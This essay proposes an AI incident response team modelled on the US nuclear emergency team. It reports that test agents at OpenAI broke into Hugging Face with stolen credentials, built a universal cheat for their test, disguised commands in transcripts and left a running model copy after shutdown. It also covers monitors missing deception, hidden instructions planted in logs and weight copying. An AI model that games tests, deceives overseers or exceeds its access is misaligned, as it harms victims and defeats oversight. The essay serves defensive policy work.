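According to Johnson, some critics ask why OpenAI and Anthropic rely so heavily on a small group of little-known nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established cybersecurity and incident response firms. The concern about depending on a few small organisations is reasonable, since METR sent only two people to OpenAI. But OpenAI did hire an established firm, CrowdStrike, for the Hugging Face attack. It also brought in METR and Redwood to study how the agents had behaved and reasoned, which is outside a network security company's usual work.

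Private responders also work for the company that had the incident. METR took no fee, yet OpenAI still set limits on its investigation. The critics' argument has increased interest in a public alternative, and Johnson's article links to coverage of a bill that would create a federal body to investigate hacks by AI. Such a body could insist on seeing records, but it would probably arrive after the danger had passed, as accident investigators do.

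These objections are strong against a new agency but weaker against a small reserve inside an existing one. NEST began as such a reserve, when Ernest Graves gave the job to an existing office in Nevada and the laboratories supplied the people. CAISI would be the natural agency to host an AI reserve because it already works with the models, although CISA has more experience helping organisations in trouble. Whichever agency took it on, Congress would still have to decide what happens when a company refuses to cooperate.

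### What the AI exercises tested

CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with private companies in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for four hours. They talked through how they would respond to an imagined cyberattack involving an AI system, including how their organisations would share information and work together.

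A second exercise that September simulated an incident in the financial sector. It took place at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models. CISA ran both exercises through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings together federal, foreign and industry partners.

The main result was the 33-page *JCDC AI Collaborative Playbook*, which includes a checklist for sharing information. Executive Gov reports that CISA encouraged AI providers, developers and users to build it into their cyber incident response plans. The playbook is a useful outcome for two short meetings, but it is weak evidence that anyone is ready, because it doesn't show whether people can do what they agreed to do.

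The scenarios also covered a different problem from the one that appeared in 2026. The players dealt with breaches in which an AI system was the target. They did not have to stop a company's own agents from attacking someone else, or work out whether the agents had altered the records. The two kinds of incident share some tasks, such as warning other organisations, but a company has far more reason to keep quiet when its own product is the attacker.

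A four-hour discussion can show whether people know whom to call, which facts they would share and whether their lawyers would object. It can also reveal disagreement over who decides to shut a model down. These things are worth learning, especially since Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the Medicare breach until nine days after OpenAI reported it.

Discussion exercises don't test technical readiness. A player can say "we would preserve the logs" and the group moves on without finding out whether the logs take nine hours to copy, only one engineer has the password, or the system deleted half of them last week. Nor does anyone have to prove that a model has stopped running. OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of the model behind the Hugging Face attack, but found another one six days later.

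A better test would use real computers. Organisers could contact the on-call specialists without warning and time how long each takes to get secure access to a company's records. They could then hand over a set of agent transcripts with some removed, to see whether the analysts notice the gap, as METR did. Organisers could also hide a running copy of a harmless model in a company's test network and ask the team to find it.

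AI responders could practise more realistically than nuclear responders, who cannot spread caesium around a city for an exercise. With the company's permission, an AI team could work through copies of the logs from a real incident in a sealed environment, as many times as it liked. The organisers would have to change the details each time, because METR and OpenAI have already published much of what participants would need to work out about the Hugging Face case.

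## Which features transfer and which do not

NEST relies on conditions that its founders could take for granted. For example, the government already paid for weapons laboratories, and caesium-137 gives off the same gamma rays in Seattle as in New Mexico. Copying a feature of NEST makes sense only if the condition it depends on also holds for AI, or if a government can create that condition.

| Feature of NEST | Condition that makes it work | Does AI meet it? | Verdict |
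|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time roster | Members' daily work keeps them skilled | Yes, for people who build or test models | Transfers |
| Duties in the employer's contract | The employer depends on the government | Laboratories do, developers mostly don't | Transfers if changed |
| One director with delegated powers | One office commands all the responders | Not yet, but a government could arrange it | Transfers |
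| Remote analysis before travel | People at the scene can send usable data | Yes, once the company grants access | Transfers |
| Frequent small calls | Minor incidents are common and people report them | They are common, but reporting is mostly voluntary | Transfers if changed |
| Regional bases | Emergencies can happen anywhere and need people on the spot | Mostly no | Does not transfer |
| Readiness times in hours | Help is still useful hours later | For some tasks | Transfers if changed |
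| Qualifications that last for years | The subject changes slowly | For general skills only | Transfers if changed |
| Radiation instruments | They measure a stable physical quantity | No | Does not transfer |
| Government custody | There is one object, which the state owns or can seize | No | Does not transfer |
| Experts who work for the state | The state pays for the field and controls it | No | Does not transfer |

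### Rosters, contracts and command

In their daily work, engineers who train models or study how they misbehave use much of the knowledge that an emergency would require. In this respect, AI may suit a part-time roster even better than nuclear work does, since few NEST scientists ever see a terrorist's bomb, while people at the large developers deal with misbehaving agents fairly often.

NEST's members include federal law enforcement personnel and regulators as well as scientists, according to WGCU (2024). An AI team would likewise need people who know how to handle evidence and negotiate access to it, as well as engineers.

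The leverage that contracts provide is harder to copy. A company that refused to support NEST could put its contract to run a laboratory at risk, and that contract is its only business there. A frontier developer has many customers besides the government, so it could decline the sale if a federal agency demanded engineers at any hour and control over their work.

A narrower clause might be acceptable. An agency that buys access to a frontier model could require the seller to keep a 24-hour contact, preserve its logs after an incident and make named engineers available to answer questions. The government could add similar terms to the testing agreements that some developers have signed. Only a law would bind a developer that wanted neither government customers nor government testing.

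The Department of Energy's 2026 order requires the head of the weapons programme to make sure that the technical means of responding to an accident are ready before a new or modified weapon enters service. A similar rule would be particularly useful for AI. It would require a developer to prepare its shutdown procedures, evidence tools and list of experts before letting a new model work for long periods without supervision. The rule should apply from the first test of such unsupervised work, whether or not the developer plans to release the model.

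Any government can put its own response team under a single director. The United States has not done so for AI, since the White House task force only coordinates. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' view that the task force could stumble without CISA. A director inside one agency would have a similar problem unless the other agencies had agreed in advance to lend staff.

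Written delegation, as in NEST, would be a partial solution. The director of an AI response team could let a CISA official lead the response to an attack on a power company, and let a model tester from CAISI lead a response inside an AI developer.

The NEST Director also declares when emergency conditions begin and end. For AI, RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The director of an AI response team could set provisional ones, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems, and revise them after each incident. Borrowed engineers would then know when their duty began and ended. The director would command only the responders, though, and would need separate legal authority to give orders to a developer.

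### Remote analysis and small calls

Remote analysis is the easiest part of NEST to copy, because the evidence in an AI incident is mostly digital.

The main difference is the amount of data. A Triage analyst receives a spectrum, some photographs and a few notes. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, as well as about 1,300 long transcripts. A company could not sensibly email that much data to a government office, and much of it would be confidential. It would be better to give analysts accounts on a protected copy of the records and test those accounts every month.

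CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about hackers who use AI agents, advises organisations to send their logs to a separate platform that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. It also advises them to practise collecting disk images and the contents of computer memory. A developer whose own agents have misbehaved needs to be able to do the same quickly.

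Responders get practice from minor incidents only if someone reports them. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of minor AI incidents, which suggests there are enough to keep a team busy. But a developer that calls the government risks bad publicity and lawsuits, whereas the woman who found radium in her old desk had little to lose by calling Brookhaven.

One remedy is to separate requests for help from formal reports. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as formal notice to a designated public body. A response team could treat calls about near-misses as information sharing and promise not to publish the company's name. Severe incidents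 would still require a formal report, because otherwise companies could use the promise to hide them.

The team could also practise on CISA's cases. By November 2026 CISA had responded to many intrusions in which hackers used AI agents against federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. These were not control incidents, because people had directed the attacks, but the responders still had to work out what automated agents had done inside a network. AI specialists could learn a lot by joining them.

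### Bases, deadlines and qualifications

NEST needs regional bases because a radioactive source can go missing in any county, and finding it requires someone nearby with a detector. Only a few companies train frontier models, and several of the largest are headquartered in or near San Francisco. An AI team would probably need only one secure office there and another near Washington. The victims of an incident could be anywhere, but the team could examine most of their records remotely.

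Deadlines need more thought. METR found that on 8 July 2026, OpenAI's agents developed a universal cheat for their test within four hours, which is as long as a RAP team has to get ready to leave at night. If a human team with that deadline were the only defence, the agents would have finished the cheat before the team set out.

The incident as a whole moved more slowly. The attack on Hugging Face began almost three days after the first message on the board, and OpenAI was still shutting down versions of the main model at the end of July. A team that needed four hours, or even a day, to get ready could have done useful work at almost every stage if anyone had called it. The objection that agents act too fast for human responders therefore holds only for the first minutes of an incident that lasted weeks.

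An AI system therefore needs several deadlines:

| Task | Who does it | Suggested deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents | Automatic controls or the company's on-call engineer | Seconds to 30 minutes |
| Give a first outside opinion | Remote analyst | 1 hour |
| Start a full examination of the records | Home team | 4 hours |
| Reach the company's offices | Visiting team | 24 hours |

Livermore's atmospheric modellers already work in stages like these. CISA's alert supports the first row because it advises organisations to name people who can carry out containment measures that managers have already approved and tested.

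Even this would be too slow for some possible incidents. An agent might copy a model's weights to an unknown computer abroad within minutes, and a response team could then only try to trace them. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to pay particular attention to channels that agents could use to copy weights. For that kind of incident, spending money on prevention would help more than shortening the deadline.

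Qualifications also transfer only in part, because technical experience with AI goes out of date faster than nuclear expertise. A physicist who learned to read gamma spectra in 2006 can still read them, because the energies have not changed. A specialist who last tested an AI model in 2024 would have had no experience of more than a thousand agents organising themselves through a software store. However, knowing how to preserve evidence, interview engineers and explain uncertainty to a minister remains useful for years, and security clearances stay valid when new models are released.

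A sensible rule would be to renew the general qualification every three years and the technical one every six months. For the technical test, organisers could give members a new set of agent transcripts and ask what happened and what was missing. If each test took two days, testing a roster of 100 people twice a year would take 400 working days a year, or less than two full-time jobs.

### Measuring what a model has done

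A radioactive source does not behave differently when someone measures it, and the reading on a RAP member's detector does not depend on the owner's explanation of what is in the box. A reading can be wrong, as the false alarm over the toy soldiers showed, but a second team with a better instrument can correct it.

Responders have no comparable instrument for AI. Japan's AI Safety Institute writes that existing incident response methods do not deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. Responders may then be unable to tell how far an incident has spread, and may shut down far more than they need to. RAND says that a model may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, so an investigator who recreates the conditions of an incident may not see the same behaviour.

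Agents can also falsify the record, as they did at OpenAI. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that prints a word and then pauses, but the output comes back immediately with a different word because the agent had run another command. METR found these tests easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but a more careful agent could leave far fewer clues.

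Investigators can still measure some useful quantities. Network equipment can record how much data leaves a building, and a data centre can record which processors were busy and how much electricity they used. If agents cannot reach the systems that keep these records, investigators can check the transcripts against the records. The records might show that something ran for six hours after the official shutdown, but not what it was trying to do.

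Investigators can also estimate how much evidence is missing. METR's final score was 99 messages traced out of 100, which by standard statistics is consistent with up to about 5 per cent of all messages being untraceable, or some 3,500 out of 70,000. That is accurate enough to describe what most of the agents did, but a few agents could easily have planned something else in 3,500 messages.

Comparing independent records is the best available substitute for a detector. It is slower and less certain than reading a gamma spectrum, and it works only if the company set up the extra records before the incident.

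### Custody of the model and the scene

If NEST recovers a nuclear device, the government can close off the scene and keep control of the device until its final storage. The Office of Secure Transportation can move a damaged American weapon, and the department's weapons programme decides whether to take it apart, store it or destroy it. These steps depend on a weapon being a single object that can be in only one place.

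Seizing a server would do much less to end an AI incident than seizing a bomb would to end a nuclear one, because other copies of the model might be running elsewhere. If thieves have taken the weights, or the developer has published them, investigators may not know how many copies exist. RAND points out that people can change and use open-source models with little oversight.

Physical custody would also create new dangers. The secrets in a frontier model belong to its developer, whereas the government already owns those in an American warhead. If the government stored models from five developers in one place, they would be an obvious target for spies. The incident may also occur in a data centre that serves thousands of customers, and closing it could do more harm than the incident.

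AI responders have an advantage with evidence, however. A complete copy of a log is as good as the original if investigators can show that nobody altered it, so the company can go back to work while the government examines its copy.

#### How NEST works without custody

The strongest reason to think an AI team could work without special control over the scene is that NEST usually does. It did not own the Craigslist desk or the pacemaker in Florida, and in Seattle its RAP team could only advise. In each case the people responsible for the place had asked for help. An AI team could work the same way with a developer that wanted it there.

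The main difficulty for an AI response team would be a developer unwilling to cooperate. Anthropic disputed the government's view of its models in June, and OpenAI limited what METR could examine even though it had invited METR in. One commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argues that METR's future access depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter wants investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after air accidents, and a law that compels companies to grant it once an incident is severe enough.

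The NTSB is a better model than NEST for this part of the system. Its investigators can examine aircraft that belong to private airlines without the government having to own them. An equivalent law for AI would need to give the response team a few specific powers:

- to order a company to preserve named records and systems for a fixed period
- to copy those records and question the staff who understand them
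- to have a sealed copy of the model run under test conditions, at the company or at a secure laboratory
- to delay the restart of the activity until someone independent has checked the repairs.

A company should be able to challenge such an order in court within days, because officials can be wrong about severity too. The company should keep preserving evidence while the court decides, because deleted evidence cannot be recovered.

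The intelligence-gathering authority in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* would cover the second power and perhaps the third. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish agents' records, including what their engineers asked for, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Publication would help researchers, but a response team needs the records long before a company could remove the attack methods and personal data that make them unsafe to publish.

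### Where the experts would come from

The United States has nuclear weapons experts on call because it pays for nuclear weapons. No private company may design a warhead for sale, so people who want to do that work have to join a national laboratory. In AI, private companies build the most capable models and can usually outbid the government for the people who understand them. A government can hire some good model testers, as CAISI has, but it cannot expect to employ most of the field's experts.

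#### The case for laboratory staff

The national laboratories are the best answer to this problem. They already employ people with security clearances, and their contracts provide for emergency duty. According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the department tests whether AI models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tests them for cyber threats to the power grid. It also builds secure facilities for testing new AI tools and assesses models' scientific abilities.

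The laboratories could also provide the secure test facility that METR lacked at OpenAI. A laboratory with the right equipment could run a copy of a quarantined model on machines with no outside connection. Investigators might then learn whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if the original test had contained no impossible tasks.

Laboratory scientists also have the advantage of independence. Their salaries do not depend on whether a company's product goes back on sale, and they have careers to return to that, unlike METR's work, do not rely on invitations from AI companies.

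#### The case against laboratory staff

Testing a model is different from building one, and most laboratory scientists have never worked on the later stages of training a frontier model, where a behaviour such as extreme persistence may begin. They also would not know a developer's internal systems, so without help from its engineers they might spend the first day working out how to read the logs.

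The laboratories are also less independent than they look. The Department of Energy has announced plans for private companies to build AI data centres on its land, and it is linking its laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI systems in a programme called the Genesis Mission. If a developer became a partner in either project, officials might hesitate to embarrass it. Genesis will also need many of the same staff as an AI response team, and laboratory managers with deadlines may be as reluctant to release them as some managers at Sandia were during the Fukushima accident.

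The laboratories should still supply the core of an AI team because their staff don't work for the developers, and training can't give a developer's own engineers that independence. Laboratory staff can learn a developer's systems through joint exercises and regular testing. CAISI and the NSA could add people who already know the models, and nonprofits such as METR could help interpret the agents' behaviour. The government should check each laboratory's partnerships before it assigns staff to a case.

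#### Company engineers on the roster

A team without any company engineers would be slower and would probably make more mistakes, but these engineers have conflicts of interest that depend on who employs them. Engineers from the affected company are the best people to explain its systems, but they also have the most reason to play down its faults. Engineers from a competitor have an incentive to exaggerate those faults, and could also pass trade secrets to their employer.

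The solution is to let the affected company's engineers assist the investigation without deciding its findings. In air accident investigations, the manufacturer's engineers help examine the wreckage, but the NTSB's own staff write the report. An AI team could use the company's engineers in the same way. They would find records, explain code and correct factual errors, but would have no vote on the findings and could remove passages only for narrow security reasons.

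Competitors' engineers could join the roster for jobs that would not show them another developer's training methods, such as building general tools, setting exercises or helping a hospital whose systems an AI agent had broken into. Members should declare their shares as well as their employers, since many people in the industry own stock in companies they have left.

These rules affect the size of the roster. Suppose it has 100 members, with 12 from each of five developers and 40 from outside the industry. If members may not judge their own employer, 12 have to step aside in a typical case and 88 remain. If they may not judge a competitor either, only the 40 outsiders remain. The government should recruit enough outsiders to run an investigation by themselves, and treat the developers' employees as extra help.

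### Whether responders can trust their AI tools

AI tools reduce the number of staff a response team needs, and in a large incident the team could not read the evidence without them. If METR's 1,300 transcripts had averaged one million tokens each, they would have contained about a billion words. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to finish.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that network defenders already use generative AI to go through large amounts of information quickly and look for software weaknesses. A small team with such tools could do work that once required a large one. It would still need people to check the results, negotiate with the company and take responsibility for the advice.

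An AI tool used to review an incident may share the fault it is meant to detect. A METR footnote, quoted in a LessWrong comment, describes an agent that used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The AI tool that summarised the episode did not make the deception clear. When METR asked for a second review, another AI tool did worse, suggesting that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

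NEST has two Triage scientists analyse each spectrum separately. For some protection, an AI team should likewise use models from at least two developers, neither of which built the agents under investigation. Readers on LessWrong asked whether METR could have used Anthropic's Claude or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. An AI team could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, without asking a company to raise a usage limit. Different models may still share blind spots, because developers train them on much of the same material.

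AI responders can also measure how often a tool misses episodes by planting invented ones in a set of transcripts, much as the Cobalt Magnet organisers spiked laboratory samples. If the tool finds all 30 planted episodes, the responders can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in ten of that kind. The result applies only to episodes like the planted ones, so the responders should include quiet deception as well as obvious break-ins, and people should read a random sample of the transcripts that the tool marks as harmless.

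Responders also need to isolate their AI tools from the suspect agents. An agent might leave instructions in a log that change how an AI tool behaves when it reads them. The tool should be able to read the evidence but not send messages, run commands or alter files. If responders later suspect that a tool has gone wrong, the original records will still be intact and they can start again with another tool.

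With these precautions, a team can trust AI tools to find passages worth reading and to build a first chronology. The team should not rely on them alone for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as telling a company it is safe to restart.

### A night call, hour by hour

Two hypothetical emergency calls come in at 11 pm on the same weekday. One is from a company that uses iridium-192 to inspect welds and has discovered that a shielded container of it is missing from the back of a truck. The other is from a frontier AI developer, where a monitoring tool has flagged that an agent in a test seems to have used stolen credentials to enter another company's server.

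The nuclear column below uses NEST's published times and assumes a two-hour drive. The AI column assumes a government team of laboratory specialists on call, but no new laws or agreements.

| Time | Lost radioactive source | AI control incident | What would unblock the AI team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 pm | A state radiation officer calls NNSA's watch office | An alarm reaches the developer's on-call engineer | – |
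| 11:30 pm | A scientist advises the officer by phone | The engineer cannot rule out a real break-in and pauses the test | – |
| Midnight | NNSA notifies the RAP team; a scrapyard reports a radiation alarm | **Stall:** lawyers discuss whether to tell the government | A legal duty to telephone at once |
| 1 am | The officer sends a spectrum from the scrapyard | **Stall:** the company decides to call but does not know which agency | One 24-hour number |
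| 2 am | Triage identifies iridium-192 | **Stall:** an analyst answers but cannot see the logs | An access agreement signed in advance |
| 4 am | The RAP team sets off | **Stall:** engineers want to wipe the server, and the analyst can only ask them to wait | A duty to copy evidence first |
| 6 am | The team arrives and finds the container under some scrap | **Stall:** the agent used an outside storage service, which will not release its files | A prosecutor on call to seek a warrant |
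| 8 am | A specialist firm collects the container | **Stall:** managers want to restart the test, and no outsider can delay it | A law requiring an independent check |

The lost radioactive source is dangerous, but the law has already settled many of the practical questions. The company's licence requires it to report the loss immediately. The state officer knows whom to call, and Triage has published what data it needs. Responders can measure the radiation outside a scrapyard without negotiating for permission.

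The developer handles the first half hour well. Pausing the test limits the damage, and a company with good procedures will also have someone in charge of the response. Slides from Google, published by NIST, describe a central hub that keeps one live record of the facts, notifies executives and organises the tactical response. A government analyst would want to be in contact with that hub by midnight.

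A duty to report within 24 hours would not achieve this, because the developer could wait until 11 pm the next day and still comply. For a break-in at another organisation, the law should require a telephone call within an hour of the pause, with the full report to follow. The European Union's AI Act would not help either, because the model in this test is still unreleased. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but The Next Web notes that the duty begins only when a model goes on the market.

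Several of the other stalls could be fixed without a new law. The president could name a single 24-hour desk by directive. A developer could agree to give analysts secure accounts and to copy a server before rebuilding it, and both sides could rehearse this in an afternoon. The agreement should also cover the kind of special access to AI tools that METR had to arrange during its investigation, since nobody with authority to approve it might be at the company at 2 am.

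Getting access to the storage service is harder because the service has no agreement with the government and may have a legal duty to protect its customers' files. US law lets providers disclose files in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but a stolen password may not qualify. A warrant is the most reliable way to get access, so the on-call list should include a prosecutor.

A binding pause before a test restarts would require an act of Congress. A developer might promise not to restart a test without an outside check, but it could withdraw that promise when it mattered most. A law could impose a pause of, say, 72 hours after a severe incident and let a judge shorten or extend it.

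With all these arrangements in place, an analyst could be reading the logs by 1 am and the home team could start its full examination by 4 am. By 8 am that team could tell the director which systems the agent had reached and recommend that the test stay closed. It would be working about as fast as the RAP team, but it would still be looking for other copies of the agent at a point when the RAP team would know exactly where the iridium was.
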